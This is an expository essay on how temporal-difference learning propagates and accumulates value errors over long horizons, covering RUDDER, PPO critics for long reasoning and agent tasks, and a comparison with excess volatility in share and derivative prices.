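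The learner's policy can also change. When a program gets better at the last part of a task, the earlier states become more valuable, but its estimates for them still reflect its old, worse play. A learner that improves steadily will therefore tend to undervalue early states, even if its initial estimates were perfect. The obvious precaution is to train the critic faster than the policy. For this reason, Yue, Yuan and colleagues (2025) set the critic's learning rate at twice the policy's in *VAPO*, a study of language models that solve mathematics problems.

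### RUDDER

*RUDDER* (Arjona-Medina, Gillhofer and colleagues, 2018) makes the much stronger claim that the number of updates TD needs grows exponentially with the delay. Its theorem concerns a table of value estimates that all start at zero, with one reward at the end of each run. A state $d$ steps before the reward gets its first update in run $d$ at the earliest, and that update equals the reward times $\alpha^d$.

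The chain above behaves the same way, with a first update of $10^{-100}$ in run 100. Later updates are much larger, though, and the value reaches the start of the chain after about $d/\alpha$ runs, so a tiny first update does not imply an exponential wait. Arjona-Medina and colleagues set aside the case of a single path with a fixed step size and focus on learners that follow random routes. The theorem's formula for the first update does not show how long those learners take.

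An exponential delay does appear if the step size shrinks as $1/n$, which makes each estimate a plain average of all its past targets. The coin then lands heads on toss $n$ with probability $1/n$, so the expected number of heads grows only like the logarithm of $n$. The value needs roughly 9,000 runs to travel ten steps and $10^{43}$ runs to travel 100. But when rewards are random, step sizes have to shrink for the estimates to stop fluctuating. A designer therefore has to trade noise against delay, and plain averaging is far too slow for a long chain.

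RUDDER avoids passing reward information back one step at a time. A network with memory processes a run and predicts the final total reward at every step, and the learner receives the change in that prediction as its reward. If the predictions are right, the expected future sum of these rewards is zero at every step, so the learner only has to average the immediate rewards.

In one test task, an agent makes 20 moves on a grid. The correct two opening moves cost 50 immediately and earn 150 at the end, while any other opening earns 50 immediately and nothing later. If a one-step learner's table starts at zero, its first targets are −50 for the correct opening and +50 for the others, so it initially favors a wrong opening. RUDDER solved the task significantly faster than TD methods with $\lambda = 0.9$, and its lead grew with the delay. Another task showed the weakness of training on outcomes.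 The agent makes one choice at the start and then receives a long series of random rewards unrelated to that choice, which makes the choice's effect hard to detect in the total.

The gains on video games were smaller. On 52 Atari games, RUDDER's final average score was higher than a standard algorithm's on 29 and lower on 23. It did better on four games picked for their delayed rewards, which suggests that propagation delay was not the main obstacle in most of the others. Later methods also spread the final total over the run. One of them gives every step an equal share, according to *Episodic Return Decomposition by Difference of Implicitly Assigned Sub-Trajectory Reward* (2023).

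### Critics for long reasoning

A language model that reasons at length writes thousands of tokens (word fragments) before it answers, and then a checker issues one reward. PPO credits each token with the sum of the critic's residuals from that token onward, weighted by 1, $\lambda$, $\lambda^2$ and so on. The critic is a neural network and can generalize from one text to similar ones, so the binomial formula doesn't apply directly. But the starting values and how far ahead the training target reaches still matter.

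*What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* traced a failure of PPO to the critic's biased starting estimates and to the slow spread of reward information to early tokens. Developers often start the critic as a copy of the reward model, which is trained to score finished responses and gives lower scores to text that breaks off early. The critic's estimates therefore rise as a response gets longer, regardless of how good the reasoning is, and the residuals are too high. The critic undervalued the earliest tokens most, so PPO reinforced them, the responses became much shorter, and the scores fell.

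At the usual $\lambda = 0.95$, the final reward's direct weight in the critic's target falls from 0.6% at a distance of 100 tokens to about $5 \times 10^{-23}$ at 1,000. These small weights would matter less in an exact table, where value would move back about 20 steps at a time and the 100-state chain would need about 55 runs instead of 1,000. But for a response of 8,000 tokens, the same table would still need about 4,000 runs, and the policy would be changing during them.

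The proposed fix has two parts. Before any policy training, the critic trains on the full outcomes of responses from a frozen policy. During policy training, it continues with $\lambda = 1$, while the policy's credit keeps a $\lambda$ below 1. In other words, the critic becomes an outcome-trained learner. *VAPO* adopted both parts and added five other changes. Both studies trained a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and tested it on AIME, an American mathematics competition. The scores are percentages:

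| Method | *What's Behind PPO's Collapse in Long-CoT?* | *VAPO* |
|---|---|---|
| Plain PPO | 5.6 | 5 |
| Full method | 41.9 | 60 |
| Without critic pretraining | – | 11 |
| Without separate $\lambda$ | 29.4 | 33 |
| GRPO (no critic) | 35.8 | 47 |

The first column comes from runs with a shorter limit on length. With twice the limit, the full method scored 48.8 and GRPO 38.9.

The run that scored 29.4 probably used $\lambda = 1$ for both critic and policy, since a run with that setting in the same study has the same AIME score. If so, the drop from 41.9 measures what the policy loses when it stops relying on the critic's intermediate estimates, and I would not attribute it to a low $\lambda$ in the critic. The evidence against a low $\lambda$ in the critic is the 33 from *VAPO*, which attributes the loss to the decay of the reward signal.

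These results favour training the critic on outcomes and using some bootstrapping for the policy. *VAPO* also ties the policy's $\lambda$ to the response length $l$, with $\lambda = 1 - 20/l$, which gives 0.95 for 400 tokens and 0.998 for 10,000. Returning to a fixed value lowered the score by 15 points. Even with the adjusted $\lambda$, the final reward's direct weight on the first token is only about one billionth at 400 tokens and two billionths at 10,000. Nearly all the credit for early reasoning still comes through the critic, which works because the critic has learned from outcomes.

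### Critics for long agent tasks

Agents that browse, shop or call software tools take many actions, each of which may be hundreds of tokens long. Liu, Kai and colleagues (2026), in *From Outcomes to Steps*, tested whether a PPO critic can tell good actions from bad ones in such tasks. They stopped attempts partway, sampled several possible next actions, and played each one out several times. They then checked whether the critic gave a higher rank to the action with the better average result in each pair. On a set of text-based household tasks and a simulated shopping site, the critic's rankings were close to chance for the positions farthest from the end. Its predictions of the final reward also got worse with distance from the end.

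Part of that decline may come from how ranking is measured. A single early action often changes the chance of success only slightly, and an average over a few continuations can't reliably rank such small differences, so even a perfect critic would seem to get worse with distance. Noise could also explain poor ranking as well as neglect does, so poor ranking does not show that the critic gives distant rewards too little weight.

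Their remedy, SCALE, resembles RUDDER. A second output of the critic, trained directly on the final result of each attempt, predicts whether the task will eventually succeed. SCALE adds changes in that prediction to an action's credit, giving them less weight when the predictions have been unreliable. With an 8-billion-parameter model, the average score on a function-calling test was 36.25 under PPO and 51.75 under SCALE. When the credit came only from the immediate change in predicted success, without the changes at later steps, the score fell to 39.75.

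Starting values also matter. In *Darwin Mobile Agent* (2026), where agents learn to operate phones, a randomly initialised critic made the policy collapse immediately. Rewards in those tasks lie between 0 and 1, but a random network can produce values well outside that range. Training the critic alone for thirty steps prevented the collapse, as did starting every estimate at 0.1. When a crash cut an attempt short, the agent learned faster if the developers counted the value of the missing remainder as zero than if they used the critic's estimate. Zero is usually too low, but its error is consistent.

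Other recent methods shorten the path that reward information must travel or use more data along it. *Multiscale Policy Optimization for Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) observes that critic values hardly change within an agent's turn but jump between turns, so the path is effectively tens of turns long rather than thousands of tokens. *VETTA* (2026) gives the critic separate outputs for turns and tokens. *FOCUS* (2026) generates extra continuations from the states where it expects them to reduce the critic's error most. It scored 55.4% on a test of long web searches, 7.2 points above the best alternative.

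An agent may not improve even when its critic learns faster. In *T1* (2026), which trained agents to work in a computer terminal, a higher learning rate let the critic begin to predict returns usefully after 30 steps instead of 50, but the agents' rewards stayed flat. Most of the hard tasks gave a reward of zero whatever the agent did, so the critic had no useful information from them to pass back. The developers then turned to rewarding partial progress.

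### Training without a critic

People who train language models might reply that this doesn't affect them, because nearly all their methods train on full outcomes. GRPO, for instance, samples a group of responses to the same prompt and compares each response's reward with the group's average. It has no value estimates that could be initialised badly, and the final reward reaches the first token in a single update.

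The reply is right about propagation delay, but GRPO gives every token in a response the same credit, so good and bad steps are treated alike. *VICT* (2026) points out that methods of this kind leave open how to divide credit for a final outcome among individual actions. The AIME results suggest that distinguishing between tokens helps, because GRPO easily beat plain PPO but lost to PPO with a repaired critic. On agent tasks, whether GRPO beats plain PPO varies. In tests by Liu and colleagues with a 7-billion-parameter model, plain PPO succeeded on 80.4% of household tasks and GRPO on 77.6%, but on simulated science experiments PPO succeeded on 24.0% and GRPO on 49.1%.

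Some methods without a critic now estimate intermediate values in another way. *TRACE* (2026) uses a frozen language model to measure how probable the correct answer has become each time the agent calls a tool. The change since the previous call is the credit for that turn. On four search benchmarks, this raised the average score of a 4-billion-parameter model from 29.5 with GRPO alone to 34.0, and that of a 30-billion-parameter model from 32.5 to 38.1. The formula looks like a TD residual, but the frozen model does not learn from its own later estimates, so values don't have to propagate back to earlier states. The method needs a short answer that a program can check, and further training won't correct the frozen model's misjudgments of early states.

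## Small errors at each step, large errors in total value

Propagation delay disappears with enough training, and in an exact table the residuals then shrink to zero. In a neural network they rarely reach zero, because one set of weights has to fit many states and training stops before the fit is perfect. A small residual remains at almost every step, and the value error of an early state is the sum of all the residuals between it and the outcome.

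### The telescoping sum

Take a run through states $s_0, s_1, \dots, s_H$ with no randomness and no discounting, where the learner knows the value of the last state exactly. Let $e_t$ be the residual at step $t$, written here as estimate minus target so that a positive number means "too high", and let $\varepsilon_t$ be the value error:

$$e_t = V(s_t) - r_{t+1} - V(s_{t+1}), \qquad \varepsilon_t = V(s_t) - v(s_t).$$

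True values satisfy $v(s_t) = r_{t+1} + v(s_{t+1})$. Substituting this into the residual gives $e_t = \varepsilon_t - \varepsilon_{t+1}$. If we add up these equations from step $t$ to the end, every error in the middle appears once with a plus and once with a minus, and the last one is zero:

$$\varepsilon_t = e_t + e_{t+1} + \dots + e_{H-1}.$$

Xu and colleagues stress that this holds exactly for any critic at any point in training. In a random world, it holds on average over the paths the learner might take.

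The chain of 100 states from the discussion of delay is an example. Every state is worth 1 and every estimate starts at 0. Before training, the only nonzero residual is −1, at the last state, so the mean squared residual is 0.01. After 700 runs with a step size of 0.1, that −1 has spread over a few dozen states in the middle of the chain, and no residual is larger than about 0.05 in magnitude. The mean squared residual has fallen by 96%, to 0.00036, but the first state's value error is still −1.

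### How the errors add up

Xu and colleagues treat the residuals as noise that varies from one training run to the next, with an average of zero and only weak correlation between steps. The variances of independent errors add, so the typical error at the start is

$$\text{RMSE}(\varepsilon_0) \approx \sqrt{H \cdot L_{\text{TD}}},$$

where RMSE is the root mean squared error and $L_{\text{TD}}$ is the mean squared residual, the quantity that one-step training tries to minimise. Correlation changes the constant in front, but the error still grows with the square root of the horizon.

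With 400 steps and independent residuals of typical size 0.1, the loss is 0.01 and the value error at the start is about $\sqrt{400 \times 0.01} = 2$. If every residual is instead a constant 0.01, the loss is 0.0001, a hundred times smaller, but the residuals don't cancel and the error is $400 \times 0.01 = 4$. If a learner has both kinds of residual, the constant part contributes 80% of the squared value error but only 1% of the loss, so a designer watching the loss would hardly notice it.

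Correlated noise falls in between. If the correlation between residuals is 0.9 one step apart and shrinks by a factor of 0.9 with each further step, the error in the 400-step example is about 8.6 instead of 2.

The telescoping sum also applies to outcome-trained learners, so it can't by itself be an argument against bootstrapping. If an outcome-trained learner's value errors are independent from state to state, with a typical size of 0.1, each of its residuals is the difference between two such errors, and its TD loss is 0.02, twice that of the one-step learner. But an error that makes one residual too high makes the previous one too low, so the residuals over 400 steps sum to just 0.1. Its start-state error is therefore twenty times smaller than the one-step learner's, even though its TD loss is higher.

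A low training loss therefore doesn't show that a value estimate is accurate about distant consequences. The loss averages the squared residuals, which discards their signs and the correlations between them, and the total error depends on both. One-step training makes each residual small but does nothing to make them cancel. To check the estimate, we have to compare it with the rewards that actually followed.

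### What a discount factor does to the sum

With $\gamma$ below 1, each later residual counts for less:

$$\varepsilon_t = e_t + \gamma e_{t+1} + \gamma^2 e_{t+2} + \dots$$

The total stops growing after roughly $1/(1-\gamma)$ steps. If no residual is larger than $\delta$, the value error can't exceed $\delta/(1-\gamma)$, however long the task is. For the 400-step example:

| $\gamma$ | Error from independent residuals of 0.1 | Error from a constant 0.01 | Value at the start of a final reward of 10 |
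|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2.00 | 4.00 | 10 |
| 0.9999 | 1.96 | 3.92 | 9.61 |
| 0.995 | 0.99 | 1.73 | 1.35 |
| 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.98 | 0.18 |

This cap makes the total value more accurate but the distant part of it harder to detect, as the last column shows. Without discounting, the final reward is five times the typical error from noise. At $\gamma = 0.99$ the error is about a third as large, but the reward's discounted value is only a quarter of the error.

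### The same sum in share prices

The counterpart in finance is the Campbell–Shiller identity. Cochrane (2011), in *Discount Rates*, writes it as

$$dp_t \approx \sum_{j=1}^{k}\rho^{\,j-1} r_{t+j} - \sum_{j=1}^{k}\rho^{\,j-1}\Delta d_{t+j} + \rho^k\, dp_{t+k}.$$

Here $dp_t$ is the log of the dividend-price ratio, so it is high when shares are cheap. The log return in year $t+j$ is $r_{t+j}$, the change in the log dividend is $\Delta d_{t+j}$, and $\rho$ is a constant of about 0.96 that takes the place of $\gamma$. The derivation also resembles the one above. A single year's return is approximately $r_{t+1} \approx dp_t - \rho\, dp_{t+1} + \Delta d_{t+1}$. Solving for $dp_t$ and repeatedly substituting the same expression for the next year's ratio gives the sum.

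Suppose two shares will pay the same dividends for ever and neither price contains a bubble. If one costs more today, its returns must be lower, and the discounted sum of the yearly shortfalls equals the gap in log price. With a discount factor of 0.96, a shortfall of one percentage point a year adds up to $0.01/(1-0.96) = 0.25$, so the price is 28% higher. An investor would find it hard to detect one point a year among ordinary market swings, as would a designer looking for a constant residual of 0.01 in the loss.

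Summers (1986), in *Does the Stock Market Rationally Reflect Fundamental Values?*, argued along these lines that nearly unpredictable returns are compatible with large and lasting mispricing. Suppose the log price strays from the log fundamental value with a standard deviation of 0.3, and 2% of any gap closes each month, so that half of it is gone after nearly three years. Suppose also that news about fundamentals moves the price by a further 3.2% in a typical month. Someone who knew the mispricing exactly could then explain less than 1% of the variance of monthly returns. Someone who had only past returns would be looking for a correlation of −0.008 between consecutive months' returns, and would need about 5,200 years of data for an even chance of detecting it at the 5% level.

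The mispricing is easier to see over longer horizons because the small monthly corrections add up. In the same example, the mispricing explains 8% of the variance in one-year returns and 24% in five-year returns. For American shares from 1947 to 2009, Cochrane found that the dividend yield alone explained 9% of the variance at one year and 28% at five. In *Stock Prices, Earnings and Expected Dividends*, Campbell and Shiller (1988) showed more generally that excessive price movements directly imply that long-run returns are forecastable.

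The match with Cochrane's figures doesn't prove that shares were mispriced, because the identity is true by accounting and holds equally well if investors simply required lower returns when prices were high. Cochrane prefers that explanation, and argues that a "bubble" can now only mean a discount rate that is too low according to some theory.

### The combination lock

In *Horizon Reduction Makes RL Scalable*, Park, Frans and colleagues (2025) measured directly how errors accumulate in a task they call a combination lock. It has $H$ states in a line and two actions in each. The correct action moves the learner forward, and the wrong one sends it back to the first state. Every step gives a reward of $-1$ until the lock opens, so with $\gamma = 1$ the true value of a state is minus the number of steps left. The binary codes that identify the states are in random order, so the network has to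 memorise each state separately.

They trained DQN, a standard deep-learning algorithm that estimates the value of each action, on locks of between 256 and 4,096 states. One version used one-step targets and the other used 64-step targets. Each learned from a dataset that evenly covered its own kind of step. Both trained for five million updates and had the same correct values to learn, but on the longest lock the one-step version had to pass the value back through 4,096 links, compared with 64 for the 64-step version.

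The two versions had similar TD errors, but the one-step version's value errors were much larger and grew with distance from the goal. Its success rate also fell faster as the locks got longer. Larger networks, lower learning rates, and slower updates of the target network brought little or no improvement. The target network is a lagging copy of the learner's network that supplies the next estimate and keeps training stable.

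Xu and colleagues ran a modified version with locks of 512 to 4,096 states and measured the error after one million updates. When the recorded sequences contained no wrong moves after the first, the error of one-step learning grew by three orders of magnitude from the shortest lock to the longest. Targets of 64 steps avoided this growth but failed badly when the sequences did contain such moves.

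A thousandfold increase is far more than the square-root law predicts. The longest lock is eight times as long as the shortest, so at equal loss the error should grow by a factor of $\sqrt 8$, about 2.8. A constant bias would make it grow by a factor of 8.

The target network, a lagging copy of the current network, may explain much of the rest. In Park and colleagues' runs it moved 0.5% of the way towards the current network at each update. Far from the goal, where neighbouring states still have equal estimates, each target is 1 below the copy's estimate. Even a network that fits its targets perfectly can therefore lower these estimates by only 0.005 per update, and getting from 0 to −4,096 takes about 819,000 updates. Xu and colleagues list the same 0.5% for their main experiments. If they also used it for the locks, the longest lock needed most of the million updates and the shortest only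 about 102,000. The training loss would be close to zero throughout, because it compares the network with its own lagging copy. Part of what looks like accumulated error could therefore be propagation delay. Delay is a weaker explanation of Park and colleagues' results because they trained for five times as long, although real networks fit their targets more slowly than the perfect fit assumed here.

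The falling success rate also suggests a cause other than small independent errors. A wrong move 100 steps into the lock adds 101 steps. Comparing the right move with the wrong one involves only the residuals between the first state and that point, and at 0.1 each these typically add up to about 1, so the learner would still choose correctly. It would choose wrongly there if the residuals were much larger or shared a sign, or if the values had not yet propagated back that far.

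### A billion recorded moves

Park and colleagues also tested whether more data would solve the problem. They generated up to a billion recorded moves for each of four simulated robot tasks, a thousand times the usual amount, and trained four standard methods on them. IQL and SAC+BC bootstrap from one-step targets. CRL learns values from the states that actually followed, without bootstrapping, and flow BC only imitates the recorded behaviour. The success rates are percentages:

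| Task | IQL | SAC+BC | CRL | Flow BC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Arranging eight cubes | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Puzzle with 20 buttons | 19 | 16 | 19 | 0 |
| Puzzle with 24 buttons | 12 | 16 | 12 | 0 |
| Humanoid in a giant maze (100 million moves) | 17 | 36 | 76 | 6 |

The scores on the first three tasks come from training on the full billion moves. On the smaller puzzle, SAC+BC scored 19% with ten million moves and 16% with a billion. A network 35 times larger, with 591 million parameters, helped on some tasks but solved none of them. The same methods generally improved with more data from the same kind of source when the task had two cubes or 16 buttons, so the data were not obviously the problem.

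Bootstrapping explains more of this failure on some tasks than on others. In the maze, the method that doesn't bootstrap did best by a wide margin, though its results varied a lot between runs. On the 20-button puzzle, lengthening SAC+BC's targets, with nothing else changed, raised its score from 16% to 71%, which is strong evidence that one-step values were the obstacle. On the cubes, however, methods with longer targets still scored zero, as did flow BC, which doesn't estimate values. Park and colleagues attribute that failure to the policy, which has to learn a very complicated mapping from distant goals to immediate actions.

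### When one-step learning is more accurate

The lock is an especially hard test for bootstrapping because its rewards and moves contain no randomness. One successful run gives the exact value, so an outcome-trained learner loses nothing by waiting for the outcome. When rewards are random, their noise accumulates in the total. If each of 400 rewards has an independent standard deviation of 1, their total has a standard deviation of 20, and an outcome-trained learner has to average over many runs to reduce that noise.

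Cheikhi and Russo proved how the two methods compare when the learner has an exact table and a Markov world. As the amount of data grows, the mean squared error of TD divided by that of outcome training approaches

$$C(s) = \sum_{s'} \mu_s(s')\,C(s,s').$$

$C(s,s')$ is the fraction of visits to $s'$ that come after a visit to $s$. It is small when most runs that reach $s'$ started elsewhere, which is when TD gains most from pooling them. The weight $\mu_s(s')$ is proportional to how often a run from $s$ visits $s'$ multiplied by how much randomness the next step from $s'$ adds. $C(s)$ is at most 1, so in this setting TD is eventually at least as accurate.

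In the example of the 100 web pages that share a checkout, suppose 10% of visitors to each page click through and 5% of those then buy. About 95% of the weight falls on the checkout, where $C(s,s')$ is 1/100. The ratio is 0.055, so TD's mean squared error is about an eighteenth of the other method's. But if 90% of those who click then buy, most of the randomness comes from the click, before the paths meet. The ratio is then 0.89, and TD gains very little.

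TD also helps when comparing options. Cheikhi and Russo define the *crossing time* of two states as the expected number of steps before runs from them reach a common state, when the runs are paired to meet as early as possible. They prove that TD's squared error in the *difference* between two values is at most proportional to this crossing time, whereas for outcome training it grows with the full length of the run. Once the runs meet, both values include the same later estimate, so any error in it cancels when one value is subtracted from the other.

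The same cancellation limits the damage from accumulated residuals. In the 400-step example, suppose two routes meet after five steps. Each route's value is off by about 2, but the difference between them is off by about 0.3, because it depends only on the ten residuals before they meet, five on each route. A learner can therefore be badly wrong about how good its situation is and still choose well between routes that soon join. When the routes lead to different places, the later residuals don't cancel this way.

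These theorems assume a table that fits its data perfectly, so they leave out the fitting errors behind the square-root law. The combination lock leaves out noise in the outcomes instead. Most real tasks have both fitting errors and noisy outcomes, so neither result is enough to tell which method is better for a given task. Bootstrapping should do best where outcomes are noisy, different paths often pass through the same states, and the value function is easy to fit.

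### When the values cannot fit exactly

There are theoretical results for one case between exact tables and neural networks, in which each value is a weighted sum of fixed features of the state and the learner visits states as often as its policy would. Usually no choice of weights gives the true values. Cheikhi and Russo credit John Tsitsiklis and Benjamin Van Roy with working out, in the 1990s, when TD converges in this setting and what it converges to.

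The Tsitsiklis–Van Roy bound compares TD's final error with $b$, the error of the best possible weights, both measured as root mean squares over the states the policy visits:

$$\text{error of TD}(\lambda) \;\le\; \frac{1-\lambda\gamma}{1-\gamma}\; b.$$

The argument has three steps. Replacing a set of estimates by its λ-return targets shrinks its distance from the true values by at least a factor $\kappa = \gamma(1-\lambda)/(1-\lambda\gamma)$. Fitting the features to those targets never increases the distance between two sets of values. TD settles where both operations together leave the estimates unchanged, so its error is at most $\kappa$ times itself plus $b$, and therefore at most $b/(1-\kappa)$. That is the bound above. The best fit also meets the space of possible fits at a right angle, so Pythagoras's theorem gives a tighter factor, $1/\sqrt{1-\kappa^2}$. For $\gamma = 0.99$:

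| $\lambda$ | Factor in the bound | Tighter factor |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 7.1 |
| 0.5 | 50.5 | 5.1 |
| 0.9 | 10.9 | 2.4 |
| 0.95 | 6.0 | 1.8 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |

At $\lambda = 0$ the first factor is $1/(1-\gamma)$, the same limit that discounting puts on a constant residual. Raising $\lambda$ shortens the chain of estimates and lowers the error bound until, at $\lambda = 1$, the learner reaches the best fit its features allow. TD may do much better than this worst-case bound. Setting $\lambda = 1$ is not always the right choice, because the learner then loses the gains from pooling and may need far more data to get near that best fit. The bound also doesn't hold if the data come from a different policy, and TD can then diverge.

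### Errors in both directions

Nothing in the telescoping sum makes a distant value too low rather than too high. With independent residuals, the error of 2 in the 400-step example is as likely to be positive as negative. Suppose the distant outcome is truly worth 10, the error follows a bell curve, and the learner can instead take a certain 9 immediately. It wrongly takes the 9 in 31% of cases. If the immediate reward is 11, it wrongly waits in 31% of cases. The same kind of error makes the learner look short-sighted in the first situation and too patient in the second. As long as the residuals don't depend on the size of the distant reward, the learner also passes the weight test, with $w(k) = 1$ at every distance.

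Residuals that share a sign push values in one direction, but which direction depends on what causes them. Shrinking estimates towards zero understates both distant gains and distant losses, whereas taking the highest of several noisy estimates pushes all values up. In the combination lock, where every reward is negative, delay leaves the learner's estimates too high.

Accumulated error can still lead to neglect indirectly, if a designer lowers $\gamma$ to make the values more reliable and this leaves distant rewards with almost no weight.

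## Excess volatility in asset prices

If investors neglected distant payoffs, share prices would respond too little to news about them. Economists have mostly reported the opposite. In *Do Stock Prices Move Too Much to be Justified by Subsequent Changes in Dividends?*, Shiller (1981) compared a century of American share prices with the dividends that followed. He concluded that prices moved five to thirteen times as much as news about dividends could explain. Economists call this excess volatility and still dispute whether it comes from mistaken forecasts, changes in the return that investors require, or the way Shiller measured it.

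### A forecast cannot vary more than the outcome

Suppose an investor knew every dividend that a share would ever pay. At a constant required return $R$, she would pay

$$P^*_t = \sum_{k=1}^{\infty}\frac{D_{t+k}}{R^k}.$$

This is the same quantity that an outcome-trained learner uses as its target. Actual investors know only part of the future. In the efficient markets model, as Shiller later stated it, the price $P_t$ is the best forecast of $P^*_t$ given what they know. Write $P^*_t = P_t + u_t$, where $u_t$ is the forecast error. The error must be uncorrelated with the price. If errors tended to be negative when prices were high, investors could improve their forecasts by marking high prices down. The variances therefore add:

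$$\text{Var}(P^*) = \text{Var}(P) + \text{Var}(u) \ge \text{Var}(P).$$

For example, suppose a payoff starts at 100 and rises or falls by 10 on each of two coin tosses. Someone who sees only the first toss should forecast 90 or 110. Her forecasts then have a standard deviation of 10, while the payoffs have a standard deviation of 14.1. If her forecasts had a standard deviation of 20, she would be reading too much into the first toss.

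The bound can detect overreaction but not neglect. If investors ignored all news and always paid the average price, the price would have zero variance and satisfy the bound. Regressing the error $u$ on the price is more informative, because the coefficient is negative if investors overreact and positive if they respond too little.

Shiller used the Standard and Poor's index from 1871 and the Dow Jones from 1928, both up to 1979, and removed inflation and long-run growth. He didn't know the dividends after 1979, so he set the last value of $P^*$ to the average price and worked backwards. Each earlier value of $P^*$ therefore includes an estimate, as an n-step return does. At a discount rate of 5%, that estimate has about 40% of the weight in the value for 1960 but almost none in the value for 1871. Stephen LeRoy and Richard Porter derived similar bounds in the same year as Shiller and also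 found that prices varied too much, though with less statistical certainty.

### What a single history can show

The bound compares variances across all the histories that could have happened, but Shiller had data from only one. Allan Kleidon argued in 1986 that this matters a great deal if dividends wander without returning to a trend.

Suppose each dividend equals the previous one plus an unpredictable change with a standard deviation of 1, and $R$ is 1.05. The best forecast of every later dividend is today's dividend, so the correct price is 20 times the dividend and a typical yearly price change is 20. $P^*$ already contains all the later dividends and changes only as the nearest ones drop out, so its typical yearly change is $1/\sqrt{R^2-1}$, about 3.1. A rational price therefore moves more than six times as much from year to year as $P^*$ does.

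Shiller mainly compared levels, where the effect is smaller. In a 100-year sample from this example, the price has about 1.7 times the variance of $P^*$, or 1.3 times the standard deviation. Kleidon's point therefore explains why a rational market might appear to break the bound, but the effect in this example is well short of a factor of five. Removing a trend and tying the end of $P^*$ to the average price would probably widen the gap.

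Terry Marsh and Robert Merton objected in the same year that managers choose dividends. If managers smooth dividends by paying out a fraction of the average share price over the past several years, then $P^*$, a weighted average of later dividends, is also a weighted average of prices. An average varies less than the series it averages, so $P^*$ will be smoother than the price even if investors are rational. Shiller also used an average of prices as the final value of $P^*$, which makes it smoother still.

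Both objections weaken the test, but neither shows that prices were right. Later researchers mostly replaced the levels of prices and dividends with the ratio between them, which drifts less over time, and studied what a high or low ratio predicts.

### Changing discount rates

The variance bound assumes a constant $R$. If investors require higher returns in recessions, prices should fall then even if nobody changes their dividend forecasts.

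By the Campbell–Shiller identity, a low price relative to dividends must be followed by high returns, low dividend growth, or a price that stays low relative to dividends. Cochrane used data on American shares to measure how much of the variation in the dividend–price ratio corresponds to each. Over a 15-year horizon, the regression coefficients were 1.01 for returns, −0.11 for dividend growth and −0.11 for the later ratio. Dividend growth enters the identity with a minus sign, so the contributions are 1.01, 0.11 and −0.11, which sum to about one, as the identity requires. Nearly all the variation in the ratio therefore corresponds to later returns. Cochrane points out that economists in the 1970s would have expected dividend growth to account for all of it.

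The predicted changes in returns are large. When the dividend yield is one percentage point higher, the predicted return over the next year is 3.8 points higher. The expected return above the Treasury bill rate has a standard deviation of 5.5 points, about three quarters of its average. House prices follow almost the same pattern. In one-year regressions, the coefficient is 0.12 when the ratio of rent to price is used to predict housing returns, and 0.13 when the dividend yield is used to predict share returns.

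The timing gives some support to Cochrane's view that these movements reflect discount rates. Expected returns are high when unemployment is high and businesses are failing, which is when people might well want more compensation for risk. If he is right, excess volatility reflects chosen discounting rather than a mistake by investors. But forecasts too gloomy in recessions and too cheerful in booms would produce the same coefficients, and share prices and dividends alone can't distinguish the two explanations.

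### Claims on one cash flow at different maturities

Giglio and Kelly (2016), in *Excess Volatility*, avoided much of this problem by comparing prices with other prices. Their main example is the variance swap, a contract that pays according to how much the S&P 500 index fluctuates before the contract expires. Traded swaps last from one month to two years, and all of them depend on the same monthly fluctuations. If the price of a one-month swap jumps, the price of a 24-month swap should rise too, by an amount that depends on how long investors expect the disturbance to last, which researchers can infer from the prices of short swaps.

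They allowed for changing discount rates by using *risk-neutral probabilities*, which build the payment for risk into the odds. In the earlier example of good and bad years, the discount factors were 0.8 and 1.1. Replacing both with their average, 0.95, and raising the chance of a bad year from 50% to 58% gives the same prices of 92 and 98. Any change in the price of risk then appears as a change in these odds, which affect the prices of both short and long contracts.

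Their one-factor example has a single payoff $x$, measured as a deviation from its average. Under the risk-neutral odds, a fraction $\rho$ of any deviation survives each month. A forward contract that pays the value of $x$ in $n$ months should then cost

$$f_{t,n} = \rho^n x_t.$$

The two-month price moves $\rho$ times as much as the one-month price, so regressing the two-month price on the one-month price gives $\rho$. This value then determines how much every longer-maturity price should move. With $\rho = 0.8$, a rise of 10 in the one-month price should come with a rise of 8 in the two-month price and $0.8^{11} \times 10 = 0.86$ in the twelve-month price.

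The variance ratio compares the movement that actually occurs with the movement that the short prices imply:

$$VR_N = \frac{\text{Var}(b_N f_{t,1})}{\text{Var}(b_2^{\,N-1} f_{t,1})} = \left(\frac{b_N}{b_2^{\,N-1}}\right)^2,$$

where $b_N$ is the slope from regressing the $N$-month price on the one-month price. If the twelve-month price rose by 1.72 instead of 0.86, the ratio would be 4. Its square root plays the same role as the weight $w(k)$ in the test for neglect, except that the standard comes from the market's own short-term prices. A ratio below 1 would mean that long-term prices responded too little.

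The variance swap data run from 1995 to 2013. Giglio and Kelly used two factors that together explain 99.6% of the variation in swap prices. They estimated the persistence of both factors from the one-, two- and three-month swaps, then predicted how much the prices of longer swaps should move. The ratio of actual to predicted variance was 1.22 at twelve months and 2.15 at 24 months. Since $\sqrt{2.15}$ is about 1.47, the two-year price moved about 47% more than predicted.

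They ran the same test on other contracts. The table gives the ratio at the longest maturity for each market. A default swap insures against a borrower's failure to pay, and an inflation swap pays according to the rise in consumer prices.

| Contracts | Longest maturity | Variance ratio |
|---|---|---|
| S&P 500 variance swaps | 24 months | 2.15 |
| Options on three companies | 18 months | 2.3 to 3.5 |
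| Options on five share indices | 18 to 30 months | 1.1 to 4.8 |
| Options on three currency pairs | 24 months | 2.8 to 3.7 |
| Gold and oil futures | About 24 months | 1.5 and 2.0 |
| Default swaps on three banks | 15 years | 0.8 to 2.8 |
| Default swaps on three governments | 30 years | 6.2 to 17.6 |
| Inflation swaps | 30 years | 6.1 |
| US Treasury bonds | 15 years | 1.2 |

The pattern is broad, but options on the NASDAQ index and default swaps on JP Morgan showed no significant excess. The Treasury ratio was small, though statistically above 1. The model may suit Treasury bonds better than other assets, since economists first developed this class of model to describe them. Treasury traders may also correct mispricing more thoroughly.

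A high ratio could also mean that short-term prices react too little. Giglio and Kelly checked this by comparing swap prices with the fluctuations that had just occurred, and found that the excess was in long-term prices. With one factor, the one-month price responded 0.95 times as strongly as it should, which is statistically indistinguishable from 1, while longer-term prices responded much more strongly than they should. One-year inflation swaps responded 1.08 times as strongly as they should, and swaps longer than four years responded significantly more.

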